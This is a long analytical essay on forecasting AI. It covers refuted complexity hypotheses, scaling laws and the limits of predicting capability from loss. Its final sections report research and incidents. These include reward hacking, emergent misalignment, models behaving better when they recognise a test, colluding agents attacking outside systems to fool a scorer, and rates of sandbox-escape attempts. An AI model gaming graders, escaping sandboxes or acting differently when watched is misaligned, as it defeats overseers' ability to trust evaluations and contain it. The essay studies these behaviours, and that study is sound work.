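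William Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing the 3SUM hypothesis around 2024 and published them after it had been disproved, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, though Gasarch noted that this wasn't mathematical evidence. He had a better reason to believe a more famous hypothesis, P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A fast algorithm for one problem, SAT, would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Gasarch knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM, only some 15 to 20 problems that have faster algorithms if and only if 3SUM does.

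*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. It also refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the core of the algorithm after an Anthropic employee set it to work on a problem in cryptography. The session produced 16 million tokens, or pieces of text, without human input.

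Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem of multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the result matter. One standard method computes the entire result and another computes each wanted entry separately, but both are too slow. The new algorithm takes a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. Surprisingly many of the wanted entries share intermediate steps.

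A theorem had also supported the hypothesis. Any algorithm that learns about the numbers only by testing sums involving three of them at a time needs about *n*² tests. The theorem is still true, but the new algorithm works differently, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The inference from decades of failure could have been licensed by the fact that the people who looked would probably have found a faster algorithm if one existed. The case for this was weaker than it appeared, because the record of failure mainly reflected where people had looked. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried to prune other multiplication methods in a similar way, without success. The solution also wasn't very deep. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, soon simplified its central argument with help from AI agents. In November, Chan, Itakura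 and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different solution that takes about five pages.

The connections between problems added less support for their hardness than they seemed to. Researchers had come to regard one problem about triangles in networks as among the most reliably hard, because both 3SUM and the shortest-path problem reduce to it. But a reduction also works as an algorithm, so once somebody found a fast method for a version of the triangle problem, the other problems became easier too. Like the stones in Norton's arch, the claims that these problems were hard supported one another, but they had little other support.

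Forecasting that nobody will soon find an algorithm is safer than claiming that none exists. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in several such hypotheses, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them "in the near future". One of them, the strong exponential-time hypothesis, is a claim about how long it takes to solve SAT. It lasted another ten years, so his forecast was a good one. The pace of human research licensed that forecast, but it supports such forecasts much less now that AI systems also search for proofs.

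Even the differences between hypotheses gave little assurance that the remaining ones would hold. In early October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their methods didn't seem to work on SAT. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which is about SAT, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This also refuted the strong exponential-time hypothesis, because the strong version implies the weaker one. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

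For practical forecasts, the damage is often small. With a billion numbers, *n*² is larger than *n*^1.9992 by a factor of only about 1.017, ignoring the new algorithm's fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. According to the tracking site Big O Speedrun, someone lowered the exponent to 1.962 within a week, with a computer-checked proof. That raises the factor to 2.2 for a billion numbers, again ignoring fixed overhead. Someone who had relied on the 3SUM hypothesis to predict that no program would soon search through a billion numbers a thousand times faster than the textbook method could replace the hypothesis with a weaker claim and keep the prediction.

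The SAT result makes a similarly small difference at realistic sizes. The old hypothesis made the time grow like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of *n*, the number of variables. The new algorithm replaces the exponent with a multiple of

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

If the multiple is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, a formula with a million variables would need about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, which is still far too many to compute. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the leading method in practical SAT solvers.

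A weaker hypothesis still needs evidence of its own. Gasarch suggests that 3SUM might have no algorithm with an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one. An exponent of 1.5 would allow a speedup of more than 30,000 times at a billion numbers, so his hypothesis would support much weaker conclusions than the old one did. He also gives no reason why the limit should be 1.5. Researchers have continued to refute related hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open whether one can speed up the search for four or more numbers that add to zero, and suggested a structural reason for the lack of progress. Six weeks later, Chan and colleagues found a speedup for every odd count from five up.

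In October 2026 OpenAI reduced the exponent for multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) to 2.25. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch recalls that he would have begun to suspect that 2.25 was the true limit if nobody had improved on it for 35 days. It hadn't occurred to him that someone might prove it. In late November OpenAI proved it for arithmetic circuits, a standard mathematical model of such calculations. If the program in question fits that model, a forecaster can now rely on a theorem rather than on the short record of failure to improve on 2.25 that was available a month earlier.

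Even a proved limit may not restrict what AI can do in practice. Hardness results usually concern the worst cases, and SAT solvers already handle many industrial problems with huge numbers of variables because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack. Fortnow thinks that AI and other methods now provide most of what people once hoped to get from a proof that P = NP. He says we are running out of real problems that still need one, though he mentions breaking codes as an exception. A prediction that even a superintelligence couldn't read encrypted messages therefore relies on an appropriate kind of fact, though one that is still unproved. Computational hardness gives little reason to expect that it couldn't plan a delivery route, because a company only needs a shorter route than its competitors', not the shortest possible one.

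## Using facts about training to predict capability

No theorem rules out an AI system that plans good delivery routes, but that doesn't show whether next year's models will plan them well. People who want to know usually look at training, and they treat two inferences as one: from past loss to future loss, and from loss to what a model can do. Each inference needs its own fact to license it, and the evidence for the first fact is much better.

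### The power law

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law,

*L* = *aC*^(−*k*),

where *L* is loss and *C* is training compute. Researchers fit the constants *a* and *k* to models they have already trained. Suppose *k* is 0.05, about the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remainder by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

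This can't go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised by the next word, and researchers call the loss it would still have irreducible. A more realistic formula adds this as a constant *E*:

*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*k*).

Leaving out *E* can cause little error in short extrapolations but a large error in long ones. Suppose the true curve is *L* = 1 + *C*^(−0.1), with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. The loss is 2.00 for that run and 1.79 for a run with ten times the compute. A forecaster who leaves out the 1 and fits a power law to these two points gets an exponent of 0.047. At 100 times the compute, her formula gives 1.61 and the true loss is 1.63, so she may well think her formula is right. At ten billion times the compute, her formula gives 0.68, which is below the minimum possible loss of 1, and the true loss is 1.10.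 Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that this omission can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Compute, *C*, is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If a company divides its compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss, *L* − *E*, falls as *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α* + *β*)). With *α* and *β* both at 0.35, ten times the compute reduces it by about a third.

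The 2020 and 2022 papers gave contradictory advice. For ten times the compute, the first recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while the second recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. Developers had followed the first, and according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained several early language models on too little text. Later researchers traced the conflict to details such as how carefully each team had tuned its small models and whether it counted the parameters that store the vocabulary. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce the disagreement by changing only how they counted parameters.

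### Why the loss falls

Loss has fallen along such curves over many orders of magnitude. But, as with the series 1, 3, 5, 7, past values don't determine what comes next. To extend the curve, a forecaster needs a fact about why the loss falls, preferably one that also indicates where it will stop falling.

One explanation is geometric. Data such as images consist of thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of these ways is the data's intrinsic dimension, *d*. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, picture a model with *N* parameters as cutting a *d*-dimensional space into about *N* cells and fitting a flat piece in each. The width of a cell is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the width, and the loss squares this miss again, so

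*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

The prediction held up well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks and could choose *d* themselves. It was less accurate for language. The exponent for GPT-type models was about 0.076, which would make *d* about 53, but they measured a dimension of at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which requires only that the exponent be at least roughly 4/*d*. But with *d* at 90, the theory implies only that ten times the parameters would cut loss by at least about 10%, and the observed cut was 16%. The theory alone therefore gives forecasters a weak lower bound on progress.

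Sharma and Kaplan also consider how the scaling might end. The model could run out of data or reach the irreducible loss. A more troubling possibility is that the data are shaped like a pancake, thin in some directions that only very large models can resolve. The effective dimension would then rise at some model size and progress would slow, and no one could predict this from the losses of smaller models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) adds that the dimension doesn't always matter. When data are plentiful compared with parameters, for example, theory predicts that the exponent for scaling with data is 1, whatever the data are like. A law fitted in one of these regimes therefore doesn't justify predictions in the other.

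Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose instead that models learn separate skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. Models learn each skill fairly suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. If the *n*th most common skill has a frequency proportional to *n*^(−*α*), with *α* above 1, then the skills a model still lacks after learning the first *n* have a combined frequency roughly proportional to *n*^(−(*α* − 1)). Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's behavior into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

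To predict the loss from how common each skill is, one also has to know how long each skill takes to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares two possibilities. If the time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, the loss from missing skills falls with the number of training steps *S* as *S*^(−(*α* − 1)/*α*). If the model learns one skill after another at a steady rate, this loss falls as *S*^(−(*α* − 1)). With *α* at 1.5, ten times as many steps would remove 54% of the loss in the first case and 68% in the second. The skills that matter for a forecast are also the rare ones that no model has learned yet, and their frequencies are the hardest to measure.

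A third explanation concerns how models store what they learn. A model's width, *m*, is the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. Language has many more features than *m*, so a model has to represent them as overlapping directions, which interfere with each other. When many directions share a space of *m* dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/*m*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in a simplified model that loss falls as 1/*m* when the overlap is strong, across a wide range of feature frequencies. They also fitted four families of openly available language models and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with 1 for exact 1/*m* scaling.

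This would make a good licensing fact, since packing directions into a space works the same way for every language and subject. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. A better test would be whether interference predicts how the loss changes when someone alters the width or the features' frequencies. The theory's range is also limited, because Liu and colleagues examined models with at most about 70 billion parameters. They expect a different kind of scaling to become important above that size, where designers have mainly added layers instead of width.

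### An exponent from the statistics of text

The most promising candidate for a licensing fact comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which uses two measured properties of the text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data.

Tokens that are far apart are less correlated than tokens that are close together. The correlation at distance *n* falls roughly as *n*^(−*β*). In a sample of *P* tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to *P*^(−1/2), so a model can only detect correlations stronger than that. It can therefore make use of context up to a distance proportional to *P*^(1/(2*β*)). The second property is how much that context helps. The uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as *n*^(−*γ*). Putting the two together gives

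*L* − *E* ∝ *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

For a collection of simple short stories, *γ* was 0.325 and *β* was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each kind of text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates without any adjustments to improve the fit. They used trained models to estimate *γ*, so the measurement isn't wholly independent of training, but very different model designs gave consistent values for it.

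Even this theory licenses only a narrow range of predictions. The models in the experiments could use a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in more than 100,000 and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale. In their measurements of Wikipedia text, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the slope of the loss curve could change once a model has enough data to use context that far back.

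The shape of the curve is poor evidence for any of these theories. Many researchers have suspected that power laws in loss come from power laws in language, such as Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives power laws in loss from Zipf's law, but doesn't predict the exponents seen in practice. But Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks among about 8,000 linked points, where each step follows a randomly chosen link. These walks contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one. As the amount of data grew, a power law fitted the loss with about a twenty-fourth of the squared error of an exponential curve. Since different causes can produce the same kind of curve, a forecaster can't infer from the curve which cause is at work or when it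 will stop working.

### How far fitted laws have held

Even without an agreed explanation, a forecaster can rely on the more modest fact that scaling laws have held some distance beyond the data used to fit them. Lourie and colleagues tested this on small models by fitting a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and using it to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The prediction was accurate, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, such as how large a step the model takes when it corrects an error. With 4 or 16 combinations, no law was visible. The scaling law describes the best loss that a model of a given size can achieve, and a run with poorly chosen settings is weak evidence of that loss.

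Beyond about a tenfold increase in size, sampling error became the main source of error. Laws fitted to separate sets of runs agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of the irreducible loss were very different. The irreducible loss can determine which design is better at those sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. The design that looks worse in the experiments eventually overtakes the other, at sizes nobody tested, if each has its own irreducible loss, but it never does if they share the same one.

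A longer extrapolation has succeeded at least once. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. If model size and data grow together, that is about a hundredfold increase in size. Companies are more likely to publish such a success than a failure, but this one suggests that a tenfold increase isn't a fixed limit for a team with good data and a stable method.

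*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and notes that simple ones sometimes break down. Ethan Caballero and colleagues studied such cases in 2023. Some curves consist of several power laws joined at bends, and points from before a bend may give no sign of it.

### From loss to ability

One well-established fact supports predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Lourie and colleagues draw on earlier findings that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and design. In their own experiments, accuracy on simple tests followed a single trend with loss across both designs.

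The claim that models with the same loss have similar capabilities is a comparison, like Marie Curie's claim that radium chloride crystals match those of barium chloride. It supports the prediction that a cheaper model will match an existing one once it reaches the same loss. It doesn't support predictions about a model at a loss nobody has reached, because there is no existing model to compare it with. The claim also fails if the training data change, and companies often change them between generations. Reinforcement learning doesn't optimize for low loss on text, so the claim may not apply to models trained that way.

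Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims about scaling. The weak claim, that loss falls as a power law in compute, is falsifiable because the loss might level off instead. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that this claim isn't falsifiable because nobody who makes it specifies which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a proponent can always wait for an even larger one.

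They are right that the strong claim can't support a forecast. If an ability counts as emergent only when nobody could have predicted it, then predicting an emergent ability is impossible by definition. The weak claim is less secure than they suggest, though. A formula with an irreducible loss, *E*, already implies that the curve will level off somewhere, so someone who can adjust *E* afterward can explain away almost any flattening. For the forecast to be testable, the forecaster has to state *E*, or a range for it, in advance.

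Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in models. Human test scores correlate in ways that let psychologists infer a common underlying ability, and nobody had shown that models' scores correlate for the same reason. The same score could therefore support a conclusion about a person but not about a model.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tests, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps mostly result from how researchers score the answers.

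Suppose an arithmetic answer is ten tokens long, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and mistakes occur independently. A steady improvement per token then looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Answers with no mistakes | Average mistakes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle and last columns describe the same model, but only the middle one shows a sudden jump in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image recognition through their choice of metric.

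The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a person entering an account number for a bank transfer. But forecasters can predict some jumps by tracking per-token accuracy and using it to calculate accuracy on the whole answer. This works if per-token accuracy improves predictably and if mistakes are independent or depend on one another in a known way. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly however researchers score them. The theory of Michaud and colleagues would explain this, because it treats each skill as something a model either has or lacks. So the dispute probably has no single answer, and a forecaster has to find out which kind of task she is dealing with.

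### Predicting task scores in advance

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a smooth curve as loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported success with such curves. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. As loss fell, some of the other scores got worse, some rose and then dropped, and some jumped. Others were too noisy to show a trend.

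A smooth curve for one task and setup didn't guarantee a smooth curve for another. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's models but improved smoothly in another's, partly because the groups used different numbers of answer choices. Which of two training collections seemed to give better results on a reading task depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. The models were mostly small, and Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods might make the curves more reliable.

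Combining many tests can smooth out some of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model's predicted score on a test is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*(*c* − *b*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *b* is the test's difficulty and *s* sets how steeply scores rise. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a test with *s* equal to 2, a model that starts at 50% would reach 75% after one year of such growth and 90% after two.

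Genewein and colleagues call this a sound framework for extrapolation, but Ho and colleagues are more cautious about their own forecast, which runs to October 2028. They call it naive because it ignores what drives the trend, such as the growth of compute. Whether that growth continues is a question for economics. They also say that ability isn't really a single number. Anthropic's models beat the formula's prediction on a programming test and fell short of it on a test with images. A forecast can therefore be right about average ability and wrong about the particular ability someone cares about.

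### Easy questions and uneven ability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven models' abilities can be. It is a test by Google researchers with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, or what color certain letters in a neon sign are. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and recorded how often each model was right on a single try and how often it got all four variants right four times each, 16 correct answers in all.

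The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Fable 5.2, which answers about three quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, managed 16 out of 16 in 74% of the groups on the easy test. (Some of its failures were refusals.)

A forecaster couldn't have worked out the 86% from the single-try scores. If each answer had an independent 3% or so chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 right in a row only 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. In one group of variants about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models rarely failed the other three. A correct answer to one question is therefore weaker grounds than it seems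 for expecting a model to answer others "of the same kind", because the kinds people recognize may not be the ones that affect whether the model succeeds.

People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide. Human testers did best on questions about images and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones, and the models did the reverse. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much more with text than with images. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its 16-out-of-16 rate by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision.

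The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the exam targets likely weak spots and doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. The results do show that high scores on hard questions aren't enough to conclude that a model has mastered everything people find easier.

### What a forecaster can claim

A company with well-tuned models of several sizes can reasonably predict the loss of a model ten times as large if it keeps the same design and mix of text. Predicting the loss of a model a hundred times as large is riskier and depends on a good estimate of the irreducible loss. The company can also predict a score on a particular task if it has found a steady relation between loss and that score in its own setup, and if the new loss isn't far outside the range it has checked.

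Advanced AI falls outside these conditions. No one has established the level of loss at which a model matches top experts, and a model that does will probably have gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning, which these curves don't cover. We therefore can't use facts about training loss to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

A plateau in loss doesn't rule out a new capability, because loss is an average over all text and a rare skill barely affects it. Suppose the ability to spot a flaw in a proof matters for one token in a million, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a graph.

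## Using facts about training to predict behavior

Knowing that a model could break into a company's computers isn't enough to predict whether it will. Forecasts of how advanced AI will behave usually start from how today's models behave. That works if trained models share whatever fixes their behavior, as samples of bismuth share what fixes their melting point, but not if models vary too much between companies or releases, as samples of wax do.

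The best-documented misbehavior is reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the grader is usually a program or another model. The model being trained hacks the reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might just write the expected answers into the program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, called this a general phenomenon rather than one developer's problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the AI risk research institute MIRI, reports that agents still cheat often and sometimes reason openly about fooling the grader.

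So models trained on graded tasks have learned to game the grading, and many people infer that more capable ones will too.

### What training reinforces

An inference of the same form can fail. Early language models often got long multiplications wrong, but these errors became much rarer in more capable models, so it would have been wrong to predict that they would persist. The two inferences differ because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, whether or not the designers intended it. A successful hack gets a high score, so training encourages it, whereas training discourages wrong answers because they score poorly.

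Suppose a model can either work honestly, for an average score of *h*, or game the grader, for an average score of *g*. In a standard idealization of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of gaming by

*e*^(*η*(*g* − *h*)),

where *η* sets the size of the update. If *h* is 0.3, *g* is 0.9 and *η* is 0.1, a model that starts by gaming one attempt in a thousand will game half of them after about 115 updates.

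But training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. And if the company catches more than two thirds of the hacks and scores them zero, their average score is less than 0.3, so training suppresses them.

Greater capability can make gaming more or less likely. A more capable model finds more loopholes, but it also does more tasks properly, and training stops favoring a hack that scores 0.9 once honest work scores 0.95. Companies then move on to harder tasks, where *h* is low again. If a task is impossible as set, *h* is zero and training will favor any hack that ever works. We therefore can't predict from the licensing fact alone whether more capable models will game more, because that also depends on whether the graders improve along with the models.

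The fact applies to models that encounter exploitable grading in training, try the exploits, and usually aren't penalized for them. We would have reason to doubt it if training did not make such models more inclined to game graders. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reports that every frontier model it tested gamed some of the tasks, in coding and elsewhere, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate.

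### One mechanism, very different rates

In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models, based on repeated runs of 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

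A rate measured in one of these models can't be generalized to another, just as the melting point of one sample of wax, unlike that of bismuth, can't be generalized to other samples. But a chemist who sees a cubic grain of salt can still generalize its crystal system, if not its shape. Similarly, trained models may respond to grading in the same way and still have very different rates, because companies differ in how many exploitable tasks they use and how many hacks they catch.

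A model may also misbehave less in a test because it recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. If it holds up, good conduct in recognizable tests will support fewer conclusions about conduct elsewhere, and the problem may get worse as models get better at recognizing tests.

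Asking the models doesn't solve this. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Does gaming spread to worse behavior?

A forecaster who worries about more than inflated scores also needs to know how behavior carries over from training to new situations, and scores alone don't determine this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits would have earned the same score in training, much as several rules fit the series 1, 3, 5, 7.

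Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, asserting, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

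The same insecure code had no such effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a class on security. So the code wasn't enough to cause the spread, and it also mattered that the assistant was wronging someone.

A November 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid supports this reading. The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Once the model learned to hack, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to have better aims than its private reasoning revealed, and tried to sabotage a safety research project in 12% of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it kept hacking, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

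"Reward hacking" may therefore cover two kinds of behavior, just as the name "heavy spar" turned out to cover two substances. Hacking seems to spread to other behavior when the model has learned it as something forbidden, but mostly doesn't when the model has learned it as something permitted. This is only a conjecture about which fact licenses the inference, but researchers can test it by changing the instructions while keeping the rewards the same.

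Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Insecure code had its strongest effect on GPT-4o and Qwen, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The same post describes an attempt by UK AISI researchers to reproduce Anthropic's study with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that even within one model, narrow training harms the answers to some questions more than others. They could use the model's internal activity before that training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly. The effect of training therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

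Cheating learned in training spreads more reliably to new situations that also have a grader to satisfy. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on examples of petty cheating also cheated on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. Several leading models without that training cheated on fewer than 10% of these tasks.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran the most informative experiment. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's training environments known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader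 to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond its current task.

The comparison is between one model before and after the training, so differences in design or company can't explain the result. The result also helps locate the edge of the domain, since the severe misconduct appeared only where misconduct could raise a score. However, Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that anything was wrong with the model, so these tests provide limited evidence that it had no worse tendencies.

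### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which is the case where *h* is zero and only gaming can earn a reward.

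Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This fits the licensing fact less easily, since training on each agent's own score wouldn't obviously encourage it. Training may still have rewarded it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, a period the outside investigators didn't examine. He also reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. An unreleased model carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%, though that share partly depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI ran.

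In September Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

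Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a security exercise, and the share in which, during other technical work, it tried to leave its sandbox, the closed-off environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severely harmful act | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
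|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These eight models come from one company, yet their conduct varies widely and doesn't track capability. Mythos 5.1, the most capable, never tried to leave the sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the security exercises. In the summer of 2026, someone who knew only the first five rows might have predicted that the rate of severe harm would keep rising, but the next three models all fell far below that trend.

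The absolute numbers are less reliable than the differences between them, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models that did harm had also generally concluded, correctly, that the people or systems in the simulations were fake.

Anthropic suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that reward hacking in training is the main reason some of its models leave the sandbox more than others. But if training had rewarded the habit of arguing away inconvenient rules, the habit should have become more common as training went on. In Mythos 5, it instead fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. Reinforcement may therefore explain only part of the misconduct.

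### Changing the training

Anthropic has identified a training decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had prepared tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, so it released a version trained without them. It now calls that a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more tasks like these averaged about 2.8.

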